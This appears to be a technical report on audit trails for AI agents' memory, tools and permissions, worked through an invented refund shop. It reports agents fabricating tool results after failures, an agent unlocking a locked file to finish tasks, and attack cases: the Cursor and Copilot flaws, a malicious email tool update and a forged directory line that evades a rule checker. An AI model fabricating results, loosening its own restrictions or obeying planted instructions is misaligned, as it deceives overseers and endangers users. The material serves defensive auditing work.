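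Agents tend to pass wrong data to later tools more often than they pass explicit errors. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents passed a wrong value to a later tool in 42.2% of the cases that followed a silent failure, but they never used an explicit error message as an argument. In the shop, a wrong damage grade from `lookup_order` would lead to a payment, and the trace would contain two successful calls.

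### Removed tools and permissions

An agent that loses a tool or a permission may invent the results it can no longer get, so even removing access carries a risk. No one appears to have directly measured how often this happens when an agent loses a tool it has been using. Experiments on similar situations found widely different rates, largely because they gave the models different signs that something was missing.

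Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on tasks with real files and databases and made one of the tool calls fail. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended with no answer or an honest report, 15.3% with a fabricated answer (a wrong or unsupported one stated as fact), and 6.6% with a correct answer. When a tool instead returned incomplete data without an error, the share of fabricated answers was 38.3%. A clear refusal is therefore much safer than a partial result, though agents still sometimes fabricate answers after one.

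When someone withdraws access to a single field, a tool may still report success and return "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and a short prompt of the kind companies use. In 45.3% of the responses to redacted values, the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it. The model did neither when the tool reported an error. Unlike Kaynar and colleagues' agents, it had no other files or tools from which to piece together a wrong answer, which may explain its lower rate after a clear error.

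As a simple remedy, Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a line before each answer stating whether the retrieval had succeeded. Across all eight types of failure, the rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. They also examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool failed.

If the harness removes a tool from the list, the model may not get an error message. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that required a missing tool. With no tools available, models invented a tool or its output in 4.1% to 96.3% of responses. With a single irrelevant tool available, they misused it or invented another in 36.2% to 100%. The second setup is closer to a shop that withdraws `lookup_order` but keeps `issue_refund`. However, these were open models, most of them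 small, and they had never had access to the missing tool.

A deployed agent can also make errors because its memory still describes the missing tool. *Experience Rot* cites the ProEvolve benchmark, in which agents received notes from earlier versions of the same environment. The notes reduced tool calls but didn't raise the success rate, and in several settings they lowered it. ProEvolve's developers suggest that the agents relied on old beliefs about which tools existed instead of checking the current list.

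Changes during a task are harder still for agents to handle. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes tasks in which a tool, its schema or the agent's authorisation changes after work has begun. All 17 systems tested, including recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored zero on these tasks. The scoring is severe, since 16 of the 17 also scored zero when a running process or another resource changed. A zero means only that the agent failed to find the new interface and finish the job correctly, not that it made anything up.

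A harness can at least block calls to a tool that no longer exists. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) describes a test of the programming agent OpenHands in which a server removed an arithmetic tool during a session. OpenHands refused the next call to the tool, but the agent could still read a report containing its earlier result. Keeping such results available is usually desirable, but if the shop removes a tool because it returned wrong data, the wrong results stay in the agent's files and memory until someone finds them.

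The harness can also cause invented results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found rates of fabricated tool use between 0% and 42.5% across 13 models. It examined 469 runs in which a proprietary model's tool call never took place. In 462 of them, the model had written the call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. A software update that introduced this behaviour would make an agent invent results with every tool and permission still in place.

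### Edited settings files

Many harnesses read an agent's permissions from an ordinary text file. Anyone who can write to that file can give the agent more access, and the harness may apply the new rules without anyone's approval. In the invented shop, a developer might raise the payment limit from $500 to $5,000 for a test and forget to change it back.

A flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, shows how an approval can outlive the thing approved. The flaw is listed publicly as CVE-2025-54136. A Cursor project can contain a configuration file that names MCP servers and gives the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve a new entry, but it then trusted the entry by name, whatever command the entry later contained. Check Point Research, which published the flaw in August 2025, demonstrated an attack in three steps:

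1. Someone with write access to a shared project adds an entry with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor and approves the entry.
3. The attacker replaces the command with a malicious one and keeps the name. Cursor runs it on the colleague's computer without asking again.

Cursor fixed this in version 1.3 by requiring a new approval whenever an entry changes. Check Point's account describes a demonstration by researchers, not an attack on users.

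Sometimes an agent can edit the file that restricts it. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a flaw (CVE-2025-53773) in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot could edit a project's settings without the user's approval, and one setting turned off confirmation for its tool calls. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction in a source file to get Copilot to turn off confirmation and then run commands. Microsoft released a fix that month.

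An agent may loosen a restriction to finish its task, even without an attacker. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented their agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this block on 24 tasks with a locked file, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while that of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The researchers count unlocking the file as a successful repair, which is reasonable in a test environment. In a company, someone may have locked the file on purpose, and a more capable agent would be more likely to get around the lock. Storing permissions where the agent has no write access prevents this.

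### How often tools change

The best available figures come from the official MCP registry, a public directory where suppliers list their servers. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026 (21,643 servers and 72,606 version records) and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. The network address of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host.

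The 40.6% figure covers only servers with several versions, and the same servers make up about 17% of the whole registry. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a change of meaning, so correcting a spelling mistake would qualify. Rewritten descriptions account for most of the figure, since 36.4% of the servers had one.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots taken over 89 days between April and July 2026. He hashed each server's entry and, separately, its description to detect when either changed. Among 18,748 servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed their entry. The busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes, and new servers changed more often than established ones.

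This concentration makes it easy to overestimate how quickly an approval goes out of date. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If changes fell evenly on all servers, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

Because the same servers kept changing, only 11.9% had a changed entry within a month, and only 3.3% had changed their description. The risk is still higher for an agent that uses many servers. With ten servers picked at random and independent changes, the chance that at least one entry changed within a month would be 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%. Many of these changes would be routine releases with a new version number.

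Neither study shows how often the text that a model reads changes. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so they appear in none of Kraishan's 72,606 records. The registry describes each server in a summary of at most 100 characters, which is separate from the tool descriptions that the server sends to clients. A supplier can rewrite all its tools and schemas, or the code behind them, without changing the registry entry. Conversely, a new registry description may have no effect on an agent. To learn how often its own tools change, a company has to save the definitions its harness receives and compare them.

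### Maintenance and confirmed attacks

Security researchers use "rug pull" for an attack in which a supplier offers a harmless tool, waits until people trust it and then changes it. This can look exactly like maintenance. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the 370 changes of host were malicious, and he expects most were routine. The registry can't distinguish a supplier who changes hosting company from an attacker who takes over the supplier's name.

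Bharti found a similar problem with names that disappeared from the registry and later returned. He recorded 778 such returns, 43 with a changed entry. His data doesn't include ownership, so he couldn't tell whether any name had passed to someone else. He also notes that a changed hash can't show whether a supplier fixed a fault, rebranded a product or tried to evade a security check.

Some evidence links frequent change to poor security. In Kraishan's data, servers that had changed under a stable identity had about three times the odds of a serious finding in an automated scan of their code. But when he checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were correct. The correlation also doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses, and he suggests that both may reflect careless development. The scanner found no hidden instructions to the model in the tools of 14,353 servers,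 although it would have missed instructions in disguised wording.

At least one malicious change to an already installed tool has been confirmed. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported that the package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark, was secretly copying messages to an outside address. Postmark confirmed that the package was an imitation it had not published. The attacker had released 15 working versions to gain trust, then added the copying in version 1.0.16. The change took one line of code and required no change to the tool's definition, so an agent would have had no sign of it and pinning the definition would not have caught it. Estimates of how many organisations were affected rest on download counts, which don't show how many used the package or what the attacker received.

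Shen and colleagues describe two other well-known MCP incidents, in which no one altered a tool after its approval. In one, malicious files in public code repositories led assistants to leak private data. In the other, a flaw in a connection program let hostile servers run commands on users' computers.

An unauthorised change can also come from inside the company that runs the agent. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said the next day that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The edit had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour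 monitoring team.

The Grok edit changed instructions rather than a tool or permission, but a company could lose control of a permission file in the same way. A review process covers only the changes that people submit to it. To find the others, someone has to compare what the agent is running with what the company last approved.

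## What each audit record must contain

Comparing an agent's current state with the last approved version shows whether the two differ. A reviewer needs records made at the time of a change to learn when it happened, who made it and which customers it affected.

### The questions a reviewer has to answer

Suppose the refund agent in our example pays the $400 refund and the manager asks how that could happen. An audit record should contain the fields a reviewer needs to answer that question.

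| Question | Fields that answer it | Answer in the invented shop |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agent recall and do at that moment? | The item, its old and new values, and when the change took effect | Memory held the $500 and $50 rules, and the permission allowed payments up to $500 |
| What did the agent use? | Session, step, and the version of each memory, tool definition and permission involved | The old $500 rule |
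| Who changed it? | The person or program, and the route by which the change was made | An administrator, through the memory console |
| On whose authority? | Approval, approver, reason and expiry date | The finance manager's decision to lower the limit |

To answer the first question, a reviewer starts from a saved copy of the whole state and applies every later change, in order, up to the moment of the refund. Each record must therefore include the new value and when the change took effect, which can be later than when someone made it, as with a cached tool list.

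Ding and colleagues suggest establishing six properties for each item of state. Most lead to the same fields, but two add new ones. The first is scope, meaning which users, tasks or tools the item applies to. The second is whether the item serves as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. If one customer of the invented shop asks for store credit and a consolidation job turns this into a rule for everybody, a reviewer can spot the error only if the original record limited the preference to that customer.

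### Why reads matter as well as writes

Records of writes are enough to rebuild the memory store, but they don't show which entries the model received. Both refund rules may have been in the store when the agent paid the $400. A reviewer could repeat the similarity search, but would need the same query, embedding model, search settings and store contents to get a reliable result. It is much simpler for the harness to save each entry's identifier, version and score when it retrieves that entry. The harness should also record which entries it put in the prompt, because it may leave out some that don't fit.

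Read records also reduce the work after an error. Once the shop knows that the $500 rule was out of date, it can look up the sessions that received the rule and check only the refunds from those sessions. However, a read record proves only that a text was in the working context, not that it affected the model's output.

A record also needs the old and new text, or a dependable way to find them. With only a hash of the old refund rule, a reviewer could at best guess the wording and check whether its hash matched. That would work if only the dollar amount were unknown, since a program could try every whole-dollar amount from $1 to $500 almost instantly. A paragraph that a model had rewritten during consolidation would have far too many possible wordings to try.

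### What recorded agent runs leave out

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) counted how often recorded agent runs contain the fields that an automatic rule checker needs. It used runs from three public safety benchmarks: 6,899 from AgentDojo, 483 from STAC and 571 from R-Judge.

| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
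| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| Structured record of state changes | none | none | none |
| Whether the action can be undone | none | none | none |

The researchers then ran the logs through MonPoly, a program that checks events against rules about their order and timing. One rule forbids payments without an earlier approval. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so the rule flagged every payment, legitimate or not. Together, five such rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 29.3% of the harmless runs.

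Adding the recipient made the payment rule more precise. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The legitimate run pays a supplier in the transaction history, while the attacked run pays an account number that appears only in an email. Flagging only transfers to unknown payees reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm percentages come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 such runs with various models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none. In the invented shop, recording the `destination` of a refund would let an auditor compare it with the customer's original account in the same way.

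However, an attacker can fake a value's origin if the checker reads that origin from text. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a directory entry, 94% of the flagged banking transfers passed as payments to known payees. They fixed this by trusting an account number only if it arrived in reply to a lookup the agent had made itself. Detection and false alarms were the same under both rules, so ordinary traffic would not have revealed the first rule's weakness. The harness should therefore link each tool result to the call that produced it and write the source into the record.

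These are benchmark logs, and a company's own logs may be better. The missing approvals also partly reflect the design of the benchmarks. In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message and has no chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customers and requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. The user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of these runs, but only as a sentence in the conversation. To make that approval usable in an audit, a harness would have to give it an identifier and attach the identifier to the action.

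Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after and trust domain. The trust domain separates trusted systems from outside content. The list suits tool calls well, but it has no specific field for what a summary left out or which older memories went into a new one.

### Eight points at which state moves

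Shah and Kathrotia designed their records around movements of state, which include more than tool calls. At each of eight points, the harness records the state that moved. The harness writes the records because the model might misreport what it read or why it acted.

| Point | What the harness records | What it can check without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: outside content enters the prompt | Source, hash, trust and sensitivity labels, and the tool call that returned the content | Whether labels stay attached |
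| Context assembly: the harness loads instructions, tool definitions and memories | Hashes of all three, and which written rules have an enforced counterpart | Whether a hash has changed, or a rule has no counterpart |
| Compaction | Identifiers and user instructions kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript | Whether identifiers such as order numbers survived |
| Memory write | Source, writer, authority label and the result of any verification | Whether the source is acceptable |
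| Consolidation | Original entries, authority label, and entries replaced or revoked | Whether links to the originals and revocations survived |
| Action | Tool, arguments, inputs, approval, number of times the approval has been used, and time | Whether permissions and approvals cover the call |
| Rollback: the harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored files, transcript, memory and server cache, and effects already committed | Whether the identifiers match |
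| Delegation: the agent passes work to another agent | Task, inputs and permissions passed on, and the result | Whether the second agent's permissions are no wider |

All eight records share one format, with six groups of fields:

1. The type of movement, step, session, time, and a hash of the previous record, which makes later tampering detectable.
2. The person or component that acted, the person responsible, and the approval or permission in force, with a count of how often the approval has been used.
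3. Identifiers, hashes and labels of the inputs.
4. Identifiers, hashes and labels of the outputs, with pointers to any full text stored elsewhere.
5. The checks and their results, the user's standing instructions, and details specific to the type of movement.
6. For actions and rollbacks, identifiers that tie the saved environment, transcript and memory to the model server's cache.

The second group includes the count because an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash may use one approval several times. For example, a manager of the invented shop could approve a $120 refund once, and the agent could pay it twice. The sixth group covers text that the harness has removed from the conversation but that still affects the next answer because the server holds a processed copy.

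Most checks in the table only compare strings, hashes or lists. If a summary drops order number 48213, a text search finds the loss. An instruction such as "Don't pay until the manager replies" is harder to check, because a summary may preserve it in other words. A model has to judge whether the meaning survived, and also how much authority a new memory deserves. Shah and Kathrotia propose having a model list the user's instructions before any outside text enters the prompt, so that an attacker can't alter the list. After compaction, a model compares the list with the summary, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if an instruction is missing. The harness keeps the checking model's prompt and output for the auditor.

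An administrator who edits the memory database or a permission file from outside the harness doesn't pass any of the design's eight points. The next session's records might contain a different hash or limit, but not the name of the person who made the edit. The consoles and deployment tools people use to edit an agent's state therefore have to write audit records too.

### A test with injected faults

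Shah and Kathrotia built a test version in Python and ran it on 240 multi-step runs, half of them without faults. The other 120 covered six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each:

- hidden instructions in outside content with a forged source
- instructions lost in compaction
- memories that gained authority in consolidation
- an approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache in place
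- a second agent that broke its permissions or mishandled untrusted data

They compared their records with a log that held only tool calls and with a standard trace of the agent's lifecycle in the OpenTelemetry format, which many monitoring products use.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | False alarms on faultless runs | Exact faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
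| Standard lifecycle trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| New records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard trace raised so many false alarms because, without a lasting record of approvals, it flagged privileged actions that a user had approved. At 2,000 sessions a day, a 35% false alarm rate would mean reviewing up to 700 sessions unnecessarily. The new records raised no false alarms in 120 runs, but a sample of that size can't rule out a low rate. If the true rate were 2.5%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 120 runs (0.975¹²⁰), and 2,000 sessions a day would produce up to 50 false alarms.

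Checks without a model missed 10 of the 120 faulty runs. In all 10, compaction had dropped an instruction but no identifier. Adding checks that use a model reduced the misses to two. This supports starting with the cheaper, model-free checks when a team's budget is limited.

Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields to see how much each helped find the faulty step. Without the inputs and outputs (groups 3 and 4), the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the actors, approvals and cache identifiers (groups 2 and 6), and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after rewriting (group 5). This ranking depends on the mix of faults. The test used six kinds in equal numbers, but an agent that never delegates work or rolls back would have a different mix.

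The results are good, but the same two people chose the faults, designed the fields and wrote the software. Some faults correspond almost exactly to a field. For example, a stale server cache is invisible to any log without cache identifiers, and only the new format included those identifiers. The test therefore shows that the fields are sufficient for the faults they were designed to catch. How often these faults occur in companies, and whether the records would expose an unforeseen one, remains unknown. Shah and Kathrotia call for tests on live systems. The new format should still have an advantage over a log of tool calls there, because such a log contains nothing about a compaction or a memory merge, but the size of that advantage may differ.

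### What OpenTelemetry records

Many teams already collect OpenTelemetry traces and may hope to use them for audits, but OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development", and had not made an official release by August 21. The field names below come from the version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* from before the move. The three rows without a field follow Shah and Kathrotia's comparison.

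| What an auditor needs | OpenTelemetry field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Required when available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Instructions and messages sent to the model | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
| Tool definitions offered to the model | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-in |
| Entries retrieved | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Opt-in |
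| Tool called | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended |
| Arguments of the call | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in |
| Source and trust label of each text | none | |
| What compaction dropped or consolidation merged | none | |
| How often an approval has been used | none | |

A trace lacks an "opt-in" field unless the team switches it on, and most of the text an auditor would want to read is opt-in. OpenTelemetry also advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. A default trace of the invented agent would probably still include the description of `issue_refund`, so a reviewer could discover that the supplier had deleted "Look up the order first". The trace would omit the new `destination` argument, because it belongs to the input schema, and the description of any tool that the model saw but didn't call.

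Each retrieved entry appears in the trace with at least an identifier and a score. If an administrator later overwrites the entry, the identifier in the old trace will point to the new text. A reviewer would then wrongly conclude that the agent had read the $50 rule before paying $400. Adding a version number to the identifier prevents this mistake.

Updating the monitoring software may not add the missing fields. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, tool definitions were added in version 1.38 of the conventions, MCP in 1.39 and retrieval in 1.40. But OpenTelemetry asks existing software built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format by default, so a team has to request the new one through an environment variable, `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN`. Many teams also keep only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough to measure speed, but if the shop keeps one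 trace in ten, it will probably have none for the $400 refund.

Wang reports that the newer conventions include memory operations, which should make it easier to log reads and writes in a standard way. OpenTelemetry can also carry a fuller audit trail, since Shah and Kathrotia's records can be sent as entries in an existing trace. The team then has to define the missing fields itself and exempt these records from sampling.

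### Two records for the refund agent

The following record describes the memory edit in the invented shop, in which the administrator lowers the limit from $500 to $50. It adapts Shah and Kathrotia's format to a change made by a person. The hashes are invented and shortened.

```json
{
  "record": "a-20418",
  "previous_record_hash": "61c0…",
  "event": "memory_edit",
  "recorded_at": "2026-06-15T09:12:04Z",
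  "effective_at": "2026-06-15T09:12:04Z",
  "agent": "refund-agent",
  "session": null,
  "item": "memory/refund-limit",
  "before": {
    "version": 1,
    "text": "Refunds up to $500 need no approval.",
    "hash": "b83e…"
  },
  "after": {
    "version": 2,
    "text": "Refunds up to $50 need no approval; pass larger ones to a person.",
    "hash": "07fa…"
  },
  "source": "Finance policy, June 2026",
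  "scope": "all customers",
  "use": "policy",
  "changed_by": { "person": "administrator-03", "through": "memory console" },
  "authority": {
    "approval": "FIN-88",
    "approved_by": "finance manager",
    "reason": "Lower the refund limit",
    "expires": null
  },
  "responsible": "support manager",
  "notified_at": "2026-06-15T09:12:05Z",
  "checks": [
    { "check": "approver may set refund policy", "method": "rule", "result": "pass" },
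    { "check": "payment permission matches limit", "method": "rule", "result": "fail" }
  ]
}
```

The session field is empty because the edit happened between conversations. The failed check shows that the permission still allows payments of up to $500. If the manager had acted on it in June, the agent could not have paid the $400. The check needs no model, but someone must first declare that this memory and this permission belong together, as in Shah and Kathrotia's map from written rules to enforced ones. The check would probably fail often in practice. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control.

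The permission change comes from the same invented shop. A developer has approval to raise the payment limit to $5,000 for an afternoon's test.

```json
{
  "record": "a-23977",
  "previous_record_hash": "d27e…",
  "event": "permission_change",
  "recorded_at": "2026-07-09T14:03:11Z",
  "effective_at": "2026-07-09T14:05:30Z",
  "agent": "refund-agent",
  "session": null,
  "item": "permission/issue_refund.amount",
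  "before": { "version": 1, "value": { "maximum": 500 }, "hash": "4ad9…" },
  "after": { "version": 2, "value": { "maximum": 5000 }, "hash": "e615…" },
  "source": "Settings file, change 311",
  "scope": "all customers",
  "use": "enforced limit",
  "changed_by": { "person": "developer-07", "through": "deployment tool" },
  "authority": {
    "approval": "FIN-93",
    "approved_by": "finance manager",
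    "reason": "Test of large refunds",
    "expires": "2026-07-09T18:00:00Z"
  },
  "responsible": "support manager",
  "notified_at": "2026-07-09T14:03:12Z",
  "checks": [
    { "check": "approver may raise payment limit", "method": "rule", "result": "pass" },
    { "check": "new value is within approval", "method": "rule", "result": "pass" }
  ]
}
```

The two times differ because the harness loaded the new settings more than two minutes after the developer saved them, so the new limit would not explain a $3,000 refund at 14:04. The expiry time lets a scheduled job check whether the limit is still $5,000 after 18:00 and, if so, alert the support manager, even if the developer has forgotten to change it back. Without that field, the record would show that the change was approved but not that the approval had expired.

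### Storage, full text and privacy

Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, from 421 for an observation to 711 for an action. If the invented shop handles 2,000 sessions a day and each produces 60 records, the audit trail grows by

2,000 × 60 × 524 bytes ≈ 63 MB a day, or about 23 GB a year

That is little data for a company, and the two records above, at roughly a kilobyte each, hardly affect the total because such edits are rare. The delay is also small. In the test, writing a record and running its checks without calling a model took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds at seven of the eight points and 81.6 microseconds at compaction. Even if every record took as long as at compaction, 60 records would add about 5 milliseconds to a session. A check that calls a model takes far longer.

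The 23 GB doesn't include the texts the records refer to. Suppose each session makes 20 model calls and the tool definitions take up 10 kB. Saving the definitions with every call would use 400 MB a day, over six times as much as the records. The shop can avoid nearly all of this by saving each distinct version once and putting only its hash in later records. OpenTelemetry's concern about size is thus a reason to store definitions separately rather than leave them out. It is harder to save space on screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that an agent that works through a graphical interface would need hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for a thousand records.

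An audit record can save space by referring to text instead of copying it, but only if that text stays available and unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping any conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as that memory exists. Deleting the invented shop's session logs after 30 days would break this rule.

But keeping every conversation puts the privacy of the people in them at risk. Customers of a refund agent send names, addresses and account numbers, and a complete audit trail gathers all of this in one place. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data. Ordinary hashes give little protection, because anyone can guess an email address or a short account number and check the guess against the hash, as with the refund limit. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers. These mix a secret key into the calculation, so someone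 without the key can't test guesses. Shah and Kathrotia keep text that reviewers must read in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

Another option is to mask sensitive data before saving it. *AGATE* (2026), a defence system that logs agents' actions, masks the data as each event arrives. It can later replay the saved events and confirm that they reproduce the record it built live. This check can pass even though both versions lack the masked details. If a refund went to a stranger, a reviewer would find the payment but not the account number. A keyed hash of that number would at least show whether the money went to the customer's original account.

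For the refund agent, the shop should keep the full text of every version of its policies, tool definitions and permissions, because these are short, rarely contain personal data and affect every customer. It should keep customer messages in a separate store with restricted access, and put a reference and a keyed hash in the audit record. If the shop later deletes a message at the customer's request, the record still shows that the message existed and which memory came from it, but nobody can read the message itself.

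## Keeping a history of memory and reviewing what is written to it

How much an auditor can reconstruct depends on how the memory store handles an old entry when a new one replaces it. If the store keeps only version 2 of an entry, an audit record that points to version 1 is of little use.

In a variant of the invented shop example, news of a policy change arrives late. The memory store has held the $500 refund rule since February 3. The finance manager lowers the limit to $50 on March 1, but the administrator only hears of this on March 9 and enters the new rule that day. On March 5, the agent pays a $400 refund without approval. An auditor later wants to know both what the agent's memory contained and what the shop's policy was on March 5.

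### Overwriting, event logs and validity dates

The simplest store overwrites entries. After the administrator's edit, it contains the $50 rule and perhaps a last-modified date of March 9. The auditor can see that something changed on that date, but needs a backup from before the edit to recover the earlier text.

An append-only store never alters a line it has written. Each change adds an event to the end of a file:

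```json
{"recorded_at": "2026-02-03", "op": "set", "key": "refund-limit", "text": "Refunds up to $500 need no approval."}
{"recorded_at": "2026-03-09", "op": "set", "key": "refund-limit", "text": "Refunds up to $50 need no approval; pass larger ones to a person."}
```

A program works out the current state by replaying the events in order. To rebuild the state on March 5, it stops after the first line and finds the $500 rule. But March 1 appears in neither line, so the auditor would conclude that the refund complied with the shop's policy.

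A third design gives each entry the dates between which it applied. Graphiti works this way, and as *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains, it marks a contradicted fact as no longer valid instead of overwriting it. If the store held only these dates, the auditor would make the opposite mistake. The $50 rule applied from March 1, so the agent would seem to have ignored it, even though the rule was not yet in its memory.

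| Storage design | Memory on March 5, as rebuilt | Policy on March 5, as rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting in place | Unknown without a backup | Unknown |
| Append-only events | $500 | $500 (wrong) |
| Validity dates only | $50 (wrong) | $50 |
| Recording dates and validity dates | $500 | $50 |

### When a rule applied and when the store recorded it

Database specialists call the period in which a fact holds in the world its valid time, and the period in which the database contains it its transaction time. A store that keeps both is bitemporal. Zep's *Facts*, a page of the company's documentation, lists four timestamps for each fact. In the invented shop, they would be:

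| Timestamp | What it records | $500 rule | $50 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `valid_at` | When the fact began to apply | February 3 | March 1 |
| `invalid_at` | When it stopped applying | March 1 | empty |
| `created_at` | When Zep created the fact | February 3 | March 9 |
| `expired_at` | When Zep marked it as invalidated | March 9 | empty |

To find what memory contained on March 5, the auditor selects the facts that Zep had created but not yet expired by then, and gets only the $500 rule. To find the policy in force that day, the auditor uses `valid_at` and `invalid_at` instead and gets only the $50 rule. The agent therefore followed its memory. The refund was wrong because the finance manager's decision took eight days to reach the store, so changing the model or its prompt would not have helped.

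An auditor who applies all four conditions will find nothing. They exclude the $50 rule because Zep created it on March 9, and the $500 rule because its `invalid_at` is March 1. Zep didn't add that `invalid_at` date until March 9, so it was missing on March 5. Graphiti's *temporal model* describes the same kind of update. When the software receives information in March 2025 that a company changed its chief executive in January 2024, it adds an end date and an expiry date to the existing fact about the previous chief executive.

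A store can avoid this trap by treating a change of date as a new version. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that creates a new version for every update and links it to a permanent identifier. Ordinary databases can do something similar. The SQL:2011 standard includes a clause for querying rows as they stood at an earlier moment, although few applications use it, according to the paper.

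```sql
SELECT text
FROM memory FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-03-05 12:00:00'
WHERE item = 'refund-limit'
  AND valid_from <= DATE '2026-03-05'
  AND (valid_to IS NULL OR valid_to > DATE '2026-03-05');
```

This returns the $500 rule. Without the `FOR SYSTEM_TIME` clause, the same query uses today's rows and returns the $50 rule. The comparison operators matter on the day of the change. *Time and Space* (2026) mentions a bitemporal store with closed-open intervals, which include their start and exclude their end. With such intervals, the $500 rule ends at the moment the $50 rule begins, so the two limits never overlap or leave a gap.

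The dates can be wrong. Zep infers `valid_at` from the wording of a message and the date attached to it. In its documentation, "Bob works at Acme" in a message dated May 15 gets a `valid_at` of May 15, while a statement that Bob started a week ago gets May 8. If the administrator typed "The refund limit is now $50" on March 9, Zep would probably record March 9, and the history would not show the eight-day delay. Requiring an explicit start date is safer for policies. Zep warns that the validity fields don't establish that a fact is true. According to *ElephantBroker* (2026), Zep stores the raw messages, so an auditor can compare an inferred date with what the person wrote.

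Keeping these dates doesn't stop the harness from retrieving an outdated rule, as the revocation study by Shen and colleagues showed for Graphiti.

### Rebuilding an agent's past state in Springdrift

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system designed around append-only memory. The software stores facts, tasks, emails, past cases and other material as events in ten files, and in normal operation it never edits or deletes these events. A separate log records every model call, tool call, safety decision and delegation. The software also saves the whole directory to a git repository, every five minutes by default, so an auditor can compare any two saved states with ordinary programming tools.

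Brady ran one copy of Springdrift for 23 days as its only operator. The files grew to 41.3 MB, with 24,035 entries in the log of the agent's activity. As a test, he reconstructed 56 seconds of work on March 28 from the files alone, including the safety checks, the choice of model, six model calls and five tool calls. This shows that at least the system's designer can do such a reconstruction. Brady doesn't compare Springdrift with other systems, and he notes that nobody has tested how well the files scale over a longer period.

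Replaying the complete file can produce a memory that the agent never had. When Springdrift starts, it loads only the last 30 days of facts by default, and the agent's memory tools search what it has loaded. Suppose the invented shop used this system and restarted the agent on April 20. The $50 rule, entered on March 9, would be 42 days old, so the agent's memory tools would not find it. An auditor who replayed the whole file would see the rule and wrongly conclude that the agent could have retrieved it.

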